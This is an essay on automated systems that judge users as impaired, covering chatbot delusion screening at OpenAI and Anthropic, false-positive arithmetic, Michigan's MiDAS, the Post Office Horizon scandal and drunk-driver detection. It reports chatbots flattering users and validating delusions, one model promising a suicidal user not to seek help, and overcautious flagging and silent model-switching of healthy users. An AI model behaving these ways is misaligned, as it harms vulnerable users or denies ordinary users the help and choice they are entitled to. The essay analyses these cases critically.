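Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI introduced these measures after numerous incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusional thinking. The company was also facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot. According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

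*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, from news articles, court documents and people's own accounts. In one case it cites, a man received a nine-year sentence after a chatbot encouraged him to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These reports show that chatbots sometimes go along with delusions, but it is harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Some of the court documents contain allegations that no court has tested, and in one published medical case the patient also had a substance-induced psychosis.

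*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or grandiose spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED", and some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. An automated tool rated the conversations from their text alone, so it couldn't determine whether a user who described persecution really was being persecuted.

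### What OpenAI looks for

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that the company wrote with help from more than 170 clinicians. The guides set out warning signs in a conversation and the features of good and bad replies. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The guide to psychosis and mania also includes weaker signals, such as an isolated delusion.

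OpenAI published estimates of how often these signs appear.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. The estimates also rely on signs in text, so they could miss someone with psychosis who never mentions it to the chatbot and include a novelist drafting a paranoid narrator.

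OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Automated graders found that 92% of the updated model's replies followed OpenAI's guide, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the update than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a model can score high by following a guide that experts might still dispute. OpenAI did not report how often the updated model treats a healthy user as delusional.

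One of OpenAI's sample replies answers a user who believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear and tells him that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, but says that what he saw in the sky may still be unexplained. It then suggests ways to calm down and people he could talk to. The reply contradicts the part of his story that can't be true but doesn't dismiss the rest, and it leaves him free to decide what to do.

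### Sending single messages to a stricter model

ChatGPT can also change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. The Decoder reported that the company expected these models to give safer, more consistent answers and to better resist manipulation.

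On 27 September, a user called Lex revealed that ChatGPT was redirecting messages to an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex's account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, describes the switch as silent and made without users' consent. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the router could act when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

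Sensitive and emotional topics include far more than acute distress. Lex found that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. The heise article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* adds that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger it. The router is a form of silent substitution because it replaces a user's choice of model without telling her, but it is a mild one because it doesn't replace her decisions about her life.

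Many users, especially paying subscribers who had deliberately picked GPT-4o, complained that they got no notice and couldn't turn the router off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one user who wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance", and compares the effect to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. Less than two weeks before Lex's discovery, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a post about treating adult users like adults.

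Users complained again when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. According to The Decoder, they reported that the router reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence in games of Dungeons & Dragons. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent users who were safe and only wanted to vent. OpenAI replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on. The Decoder cautions that these Reddit posters are unusually engaged and technically skilled, and that OpenAI built the router for a much broader audience. The complaints don't show how often the router made these mistakes.

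The two main demands are for notice and an opt-out, and notice is easier to defend. It is easy to provide, and without it a misjudged user doesn't know there is anything to correct. By the time of the Reddit session, some users were seeing labels showing that another model had retried the reply. With an opt-out, the people most at risk may be the most eager to use it. For example, someone convinced that GPT-4o is conscious has a strong reason to switch off a router that reacts to questions about the model's awareness.

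OpenAI (2025) reported in October that it had changed the system to send these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes a system that looks for risks that build up over one conversation or several. A specially trained model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious concern. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion. The announcement doesn't mention the router or an opt-out, so it is unclear whether the router still works as it did in 2025.

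In OpenAI's tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT more cautious in a later conversation without the user knowing why. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, but the announcement doesn't specify how long or describe any way for users to read or correct them. OpenAI also found that users overall had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, but this average could hide poor replies to the few people whose summaries are wrong.

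### Anthropic's reminder in long conversations

Anthropic uses written instructions to screen for similar signs. In some long conversations, its software adds a "long conversation reminder" to the end of the user's message. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* reproduces parts of this reminder. According to the reminder, Claude should not begin replies with praise and should evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing. If Claude notices signs that someone may unknowingly be experiencing "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved.

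Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the standing instructions the company gave Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to them, the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations, and Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. The document doesn't give the reminder's text.

Fitzgerald's main complaint is that users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning, and so see Claude being told to look for symptoms of mental illness in them. He argues that this made people doubt themselves and feel judged. One user told him that every long conversation turned into a discussion of the reminders. Fitzgerald gives no figures for how many users had these experiences. He also claims that the reminder treats long conversations as inherently suspicious. The wording he quotes doesn't support this, since Claude is told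 to react to signs of illness, not to length. But Claude receives the reminder because the conversation is long, whether or not the user has shown any such signs.

ChatGPT users were angry that OpenAI hid its screening, while Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to hide its own. Hidden screening would spare users from watching themselves be assessed, but it would also prevent them from objecting to a wrong assessment. Fitzgerald also asks for explanations, consent and opt-outs, which a fully hidden system couldn't offer. A company could explain its screening before a conversation starts without displaying the instructions during it.

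The Opus 4.7 instructions repeat the warning about psychosis and mania and add a sentence about disagreement: "Reasonable disagreements between the person and Claude should not be considered detachment from reality." The rule is useful, but Claude has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. If Claude is wrong about the facts, it may also misjudge how reasonable the user is, just as PE-TER would misjudge a patient if it used its own recommendation as evidence against them.

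Outsiders can see only part of Claude's instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the published prompt for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, had dropped some rules meant to discourage dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking. When he asked the model about a rule missing from the published prompt, its reply was that Anthropic adds instructions depending on which features are switched on. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off.

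### How many flags would be right

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, so the values here are assumptions. Suppose 700 of every million users (0.07%) have psychosis or mania. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them and misses 70. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 9,990 people.

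| Assumed specificity | True cases flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,990 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 1,000 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

A detector that correctly clears 99% of healthy users would still be wrong in 94% of its flags. For more than half of its flags to be right, it would have to correctly clear more than about 99.94% of healthy users.

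The 0.07% figure doesn't show how accurate OpenAI's detector is, because the company hasn't said whether it corrected the figure for errors. If the figure is the raw share of users flagged, at most 0.07% of users can be false positives, which would make the specificity very high. But some or even all of the flagged users could still be well.

### What a weak flag can justify

A flag that is right about 6% of the time is still informative, since only 0.07% of all users are ill. But with 16 false flags for every true one, responding to flags does more good than harm only if the response helps each ill user more than 16 times as much as it harms each healthy one.

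A gentle question could easily meet that condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking a flagged user how she is doing provides 50 units of benefit if she is ill and does 1 unit of harm, by annoying her, if she is well. The total benefit is 31,500 and the total harm is 9,990. Now suppose the company instead restricts flagged users to a stricter model for several months, which provides 100 units of benefit to each user who is ill and does 20 units of harm to each user who is well. The total benefit is 63,000, but the total harm is almost 200,000.

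With a specificity of 99.9%, the harm from the restriction would fall to about 20,000, less than the benefit. But this calculation only compares consequences and doesn't establish that a company has the right to restrict an adult it has correctly identified as ill.

Asking users also provides new evidence. If their answers were as accurate as the first flag, and the errors were independent, 567 true cases and about 100 healthy people would still be flagged, so 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. The novelist could clear up the mistake by explaining that she is writing a book, while running the same detector on the same text would only repeat it. A reassuring answer makes illness less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some people with psychosis would also give one.

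A chatbot that asks a user about possible delusion or distress should keep the question light. If Claude suspects a crisis, Anthropic instructs it to express its concern directly and offer help rather than ask safety assessment questions.

The longer a restriction lasts, the more healthy people it affects. If a detector with 99% specificity checks users every week and its errors are independent, it will flag 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. With 99.9% specificity, it will flag 5%. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write fiction or have unusual religious beliefs. Fewer people would be affected, but they would be restricted almost all the time. OpenAI's router avoids this build-up by switching models for only one message at a time, so it is easier to justify than a lasting label on a user's account.

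### Tests of how chatbots respond

Three recent studies tested how chatbots respond to people who seem delusional or in crisis. Only *Lost in Delusion* measured how often models wrongly detect delusion.

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study that Elaine Shen and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March. The researchers wrote 79 prompts that expressed symptoms such as suspiciousness, grandiosity or disturbed perception, and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and wording. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-5 Auto and the free version of ChatGPT. Two clinicians then independently rated how appropriate the 474 replies were.

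The free version's replies to psychotic prompts had 43 times the odds of a less appropriate rating compared with its replies to neutral prompts. For GPT-5 Auto, the odds were about nine times as high. If 5% of the free version's replies to neutral prompts were poor, for example, 43 times the odds would mean that 69% of its replies to psychotic prompts were poor, which is about 14 times as many. The study gives good evidence that these versions handled psychotic prompts much worse than ordinary ones, although OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time it was published. The researchers plan to examine separately whether the chatbot recognised the symptoms, avoided reinforcing them, acknowledged the urgency and offered resources.

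Aquilina and colleagues tested six models in 4,200 conversations of 16 exchanges each. Another AI model played the users, 30 fictional people based on features of the team's 40 real cases. Each user became steadily more distressed and eventually disclosed self-harm or an intent to harm someone. The researchers ran each conversation in two versions, one with a delusion and one with distress alone, to measure the effect of the delusion. An AI judge scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

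GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated delusional content in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. Some models also offered help less often when the user had a delusion. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of conversations with distress alone, but in only 22% of those with a delusion.

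These models could still recognise distress. When the researchers told them to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate nearly as often when a delusion was present as when it was not. Telling a model to look for delusion and then plan its response made it less likely to confirm the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each time a chatbot leaves a delusional premise unchallenged, the premise becomes harder to challenge later. If they are right, Anthropic has a good reason to remind Claude of its instructions in long conversations.

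A model can also defer too much to someone who has no delusion. In one conversation, a fictional widow said she had stopped taking her blood pressure medicine and asked the chatbot not to call anyone. Qwen3-30B-A3B concluded in a preliminary assessment that she intended to die, but then promised to honour her request and praised her courage. The model correctly identified a crisis but treated her wish to be left alone as a reason not to suggest any help.

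The safest models could be dismissive of users' feelings. In delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 for dismissiveness on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. One fictional user, a security consultant, thought that Claude must be more than a pattern matcher because it had anticipated a clause in a contract. Claude correctly explained that the clause was standard, but it also told him that his reliance on Claude was a warning sign and offered no sympathy. Clinical guidance for psychosis recommends acknowledging a person's distress without agreeing with the delusion, and GPT-5.5 did both more often.

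*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model received the same scripted messages in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, but the score for giving safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score dropped to 3.6 in the early exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for safe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

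A model can therefore get better at detecting that someone is in danger while getting worse at deferring to a professional when it should. The study reports no false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini is better at distinguishing crises from ordinary distress or just flags a crisis more readily.

The same study explains users' dissent as irrational. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that newer models lacked its empathy. The study's AI judge gave all three models almost the same empathy score. The study suggests that users remembered a few unusually good replies and forgot the mediocre ones. It interprets the protest as a grief reaction, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

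The evidence for that label is weak. No human experts checked the judge's scores. The researchers also tested the models outside ChatGPT with their own short prompt, so they didn't measure what the protesters had experienced, which may have included the safety router. OpenAI took an earlier version of the complaint more seriously and made GPT-5's tone warmer after users called it cold.

### Sane people whom a detector flags

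*Lost in Delusion* provides the best data on false positives. The researchers had four of the models judge, message by message, whether a simulated user was delusional, and compared the models' answers with what the simulated users had been told to express.

| Model | Delusional messages missed | Messages with distress alone wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 80% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% | 3% |
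| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 62% |

Models that missed fewer delusions flagged more healthy people. None comes close to the specificity needed to screen a whole population. The fictional users were all distressed, so ordinary users might trigger fewer false flags, but even Qwen3-30B-A3B's 3% false-flag rate would produce about 30,000 false flags per million users. The researchers did not measure this rate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, so those models' good results with delusional users don't show that they rarely misjudge others.

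One of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes was to record a "spiritual-messianic" delusion in a fictional former teacher who disagreed with her sister about their sick mother's care. The woman was interested in holistic spirituality and wanted to use sage smudging and lavender oil instead of the hospital's drugs. She felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit, and her sister called her irrational. The model recommended gently challenging her thinking, then asked her why she thought the doctors were giving up.

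Aquilina and colleagues object that this response interrogated a worried daughter. The question was mild, and stopping the drugs could have been dangerous, so the chatbot had good reason to discuss them. But it could have explained what the drugs were for without treating her as ill. She may have been wrong about sage and lavender, but that would be a mistake about medicine, and her talk of spirit expressed a religious outlook that many people share. If an app kept a record of her as ill, it might treat everything she later wrote about her faith as further evidence.

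In another version of the conversation, the same fictional woman believed that carers were poisoning her mother and that God was using her as a vessel to rescue her mother. She planned to take her mother out of the facility. The two versions share much of their spiritual vocabulary, but she claims a divine mission and accuses specific people of a crime only in this one, so a detector that reacts to vocabulary alone will confuse them.

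There is much less evidence about other unusual beliefs. None of the three studies reports how often a chatbot flags political dissidents or healthy people describing religious experiences. *Lost in Delusion* also left out delusions of persecution, where mistakes could be especially serious. A journalist whose government is monitoring her phone might sound much like someone who only imagines it, and a chatbot can't tell from her description whether the monitoring is real.

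### Users who hand decisions over

Screening looks for people whose beliefs seem disturbed. *Who's in Charge?* also found people who willingly gave Claude control over personal decisions. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some asked it for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called it "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions, and told it "you know better than me". Claude did not override these users, because they had asked it to decide.

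In one study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings may teach it to take over more decisions. But users may feel differently later. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one explained that "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did after a conversation.

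Labelling all these users as impaired would be a mistake. Someone who asks for help with an awkward message may know exactly what she wants to say. According to the study, adults sometimes choose to defer to others, and deferring is harmful only if it leaves them with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values.

Claude also described users' partners and relatives, who weren't in the conversation, as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and recommended what to do about the relationship. The Decoder gives the example of a person in a difficult relationship who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without asking further questions, it treats the partner's side of a disagreement as a defect after hearing only the user's side. The partner doesn't know about the label and can't contest it. Some partners really are abusive, so refusing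 to discuss the possibility could also leave a user in danger.

Later models may do this less. Anthropic studied people who asked Claude for personal guidance in March and April 2026 and used what it learned to create training data. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

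## Case records from benefits, bookkeeping and cars

A company that screens chatbot users seldom finds out whether the people it flagged were unwell. Michigan's unemployment agency and the British Post Office did learn that they had wrongly accused many people based on computer records, but only years later, after judges and official reviewers re-examined the cases. Both used conventional software, which follows rules programmers wrote, rather than machine learning.

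Officials at both organisations inferred that people were dishonest rather than irrational, but their reasoning had the same form as in the case of the patient who refused the blood thinner. When a person's account conflicted with a computer's output, officials attributed the conflict to a defect in the person. With cars that detect drunk drivers, the person may actually be impaired, and these cars provide the best argument for letting a machine override someone.

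### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to manage unemployment claims. The software compared claimants' reports with information from employers. In a reply to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said it had programmed MiDAS to allow payments to be stopped when it received conflicting information about a material fact.

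Many of the conflicts came from the agency's arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency divided them evenly among the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no wages for them. Averaging her $6,000 over 13 weeks makes it look as if she earned about $460 every week, so her honest report appears false.

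*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, recounts the claimants' allegations about what happened next. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If nobody answered, MiDAS issued a finding that the claimant had intentionally misrepresented the facts.

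Under this procedure, the mismatch counted as proof of a false statement, and silence counted as proof that the person had meant to deceive. But someone who never saw the questionnaire would also be silent, so silence was almost no evidence of intent.

The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. A person with $5,000 in disputed benefits could owe $25,000 before interest. The agency collected these debts by seizing wages and tax refunds. A claimant had 30 days to protest, but someone who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the notice too, and some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

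### What the agency found when it checked

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. In 2016 it reviewed more than 20,000 of them and reversed about 93%. It then turned to roughly 28,000 findings in which staff had taken some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages played a part in 72% of those reversals.

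The lower rate suggests that staff prevented some mistakes, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, a later review found that nearly half of the findings they had worked on were wrong. A staff member who sees a calculated wage and an unanswered questionnaire has no reason to doubt either without contacting the employer or the claimant.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant reported everything correctly, since the agency may have lacked evidence of intent. The agency upheld the other 7,582 findings, so some of the suspected fraud appears to have been real.

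By August 2017 the agency had finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, as it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Claimants had also sued in 2015, and Michigan's Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, nine years after MiDAS began operating.

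The same agency later made the opposite mistake. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including claims by people in prison. Because this happened during the pandemic, we can't conclude that ending automated fraud findings caused the payments, but they show why an agency can't accept whatever claimants report.

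### Branch operators against the Horizon record

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu maintained, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as a real loss and told the sub-postmaster to repay it.

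In a 2019 judgment, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that software errors in Horizon had produced shortfalls when no money was missing, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge. An operator who insisted she had taken nothing might therefore have been right, but she couldn't see the records that would have proved it.

Horizon also gave her no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. When she closed her accounts, she could only make up the difference or transfer the debt to a central account, and she had to phone a helpline if she disagreed with the figure. If she signed off accounts she knew didn't balance, so that the branch could keep trading, she risked a charge of false accounting.

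Many operators later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. Hundreds of similar complaints would have been evidence about the software, but the Post Office missed it by explaining each complaint as theft or incompetence in one branch. The obedient robot that Milli and colleagues simulated did better, because it treated orders it could not explain as signs of a fault in its own model.

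At her trial for theft, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer hoped that the case would deter other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". He interpreted the growing number of objections as a fashion among defendants, but a faulty system would also lead more defendants to object.

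### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's record harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had worked properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

The change had a practical reason. Criminal trials use computer records constantly, and calling an expert to vouch for every bank statement would waste a lot of time. Defendants can also rebut the presumption. But to do so, an operator needed error logs that Fujitsu held, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it knew.

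General reliability was also a poor answer to her objection. A system that correctly balances 9,999 of every 10,000 accounts would still create 12 false shortfalls a year if 10,000 branches closed their accounts monthly. Like PE-TER, it would be less reliable in disputed cases than overall, because operators would probably dispute the false shortfalls.

The presumption doesn't explain everything, because the Post Office had its own reasons to doubt the software. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) reproduces Williams's finding that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports that the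 Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted operators.

In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office said its senior managers had little experience with IT when Horizon was introduced. It said it deeply regretted that a belief in Horizon's reliability had developed. Inexperience may explain the managers' initial trust in the system, but it doesn't explain why that trust lasted through years of complaints.

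### Convictions, appeals and redress

BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions of sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the cases that ended in convictions, using the right of private organisations in England and Wales to prosecute. In those cases it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it did not have to persuade an independent prosecutor that money was missing.

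Operators began to win only when they combined their cases. About 555 of them joined a group lawsuit, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry records that Fraser accepted their main contentions "without reservation" in two judgments. In the second, he compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, more than ten years after her trial. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland passed its own. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who were guilty. Otherwise, hundreds of people would have had to wait for individual appeals, and some would have died before theirs were heard.

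Payments have continued since. *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's reply to the inquiry, reports that over £1.2 billion has been paid to 9,100 people. Many were never prosecuted but had repaid shortfalls with their own money. The Post Office set 31 January 2026 as the deadline for new applications to its main shortfall scheme.

The law on computer evidence has changed more slowly. BCS and other organisations asked for a review of the presumption that computer evidence is reliable, and the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in 2025. The Post Office inquiry's second report was still to come at the start of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

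### Why neither scandal gives a failure rate

Records like these can show that a particular failure happened and how. In Michigan, reviewers traced wrong findings to averaged wages. In Britain, judges could compare what operators had said with Fujitsu's internal records. Such details help system designers because they identify the step at which someone could have caught the mistake.

We can't tell from these records how often automated systems fail in this way. Michigan's 93% is a share of the fully automated fraud findings that the agency reviewed, not of all unemployment claims or all automated government decisions. Inquiries also start because something has gone badly wrong, so a benefits system that handles claims well doesn't get one.

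The share of Horizon accusations that were false is unknown. Some operators probably did steal, but the 2024 law cleared people without a review of each case, and much of the evidence is gone after twenty years.

### The case for a car that overrides its driver

In January 2019, a driver whose blood-alcohol level was almost four times the legal limit hit a family's car in Lexington, Kentucky. The crash killed Rana Abbas Taylor's sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that Congress attached an act named after the family to the 2021 infrastructure law. The act directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and can stop them from driving.

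Stopping a drunk driver can be justified without paternalism, because the people in the other car never agreed to the risk she is willing to take. There is also no time for a hearing, since she may crash within minutes of starting the engine. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or above the limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. These were about 30% of all traffic deaths.

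The evidence of impairment can also be good. Alcohol weakens the judgement a driver uses to decide whether she is fit to drive, so her saying she feels fine is little evidence that she is. A sensor can measure alcohol before she says anything, so the finding doesn't rest on her disagreement with the car. It therefore meets Christensen's independence requirement, unlike MiDAS's inference from silence. The restriction is also narrow, because she can still take a taxi and it ends when she is sober.

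The argument is weaker for some of the technology the act permits. The act allows a car to measure blood alcohol, or to monitor how someone drives and identify whether she "may be impaired". Representative Thomas Massie, who led an attempt to remove the act's funding, gives the example of a mother whose car shuts down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Her swerve was good driving, and she had information the car lacked because she saw the animal.

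Even when something is wrong with a driver, her behaviour doesn't always show what it is. In its January 2024 notice on the rule, NHTSA listed distinguishing between alcohol, drowsiness and distraction as an unsolved problem. The cause matters because a distracted driver may need only a warning sound, while a drunk driver needs to stop.

### How accurate the detection would have to be

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) describes a review of 331 detection technologies. The reviewers found no commercial product that could estimate a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol impairment during driving. Breath and skin sensors were closest to ready. In its 2026 report, NHTSA called the error rate around the legal limit "unacceptably high" and knew of no technology that was even claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

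Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that detecting impaired drivers with 99.9% accuracy could still mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. One error per thousand trips would be 227 million a year. NHTSA doesn't explain why its range is lower, but only new cars would have the technology at first.

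The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, raised a similar concern in 2024. It wrote that a false positive rate of one in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers each day. If every car had the technology, the number would be about 62,000 a day.

NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. If detection were 99.9% accurate, nearly two thirds of the drivers stopped would be under the limit.

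Those wrong stops have to be weighed against the lives saved. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), a fact sheet from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, attributes to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety an estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That is about four fifths of the deaths NHTSA counted, so the estimate assumes that nearly every car has the technology and that it nearly always works. On that assumption, 227 million wrong stops would mean about 23,000 for each life saved.

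Many people would accept a car wrongly stopping a driver if she could blow into a tube and leave a minute later, but far fewer would if it stranded her on an empty road at night. The act requires the initial detection to work passively, without any action by the people in the car, but its definition of the technology doesn't rule out a breath test afterwards.

Some drivers would also be wrongly stopped more often than others. NHTSA counts it as a false positive when a system stops a driver who has been drinking but is below the legal limit. A breath sensor would probably produce more false positives for such drivers than for those who had drunk nothing, though stopping a driver who had been drinking might still prevent a crash. If a camera system misclassified an eye condition as drunkenness, stopping the driver would have no such benefit, and the system might stop the same sober person every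 morning.

Intervening before the car moves is safest. NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could cause another vehicle to hit it or leave an impaired driver stranded in an unfamiliar area. So correctly detecting that a driver is impaired isn't enough to decide what the car should do.

### The mandate in late 2026

The act gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue a final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's February 2026 report set no date. According to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate, the agency had not proposed a rule by late October. No driver in the United States has yet lost the use of a car under this mandate, so the arguments about it concern a future system.

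MADD thinks the technology is close. In its fact sheet, it points out that the supplier Seeing Machines announced alcohol detection in September 2025, and that another supplier, Smart Eye, expects its system to be in two Japanese models in 2028. MADD adds that software for existing driver cameras could add as little as a few dollars to the price of a car. These announcements show that suppliers expect to sell such systems, but they don't show how often the systems will be wrong. NHTSA says nobody has independently verified the accuracy the agency would need.

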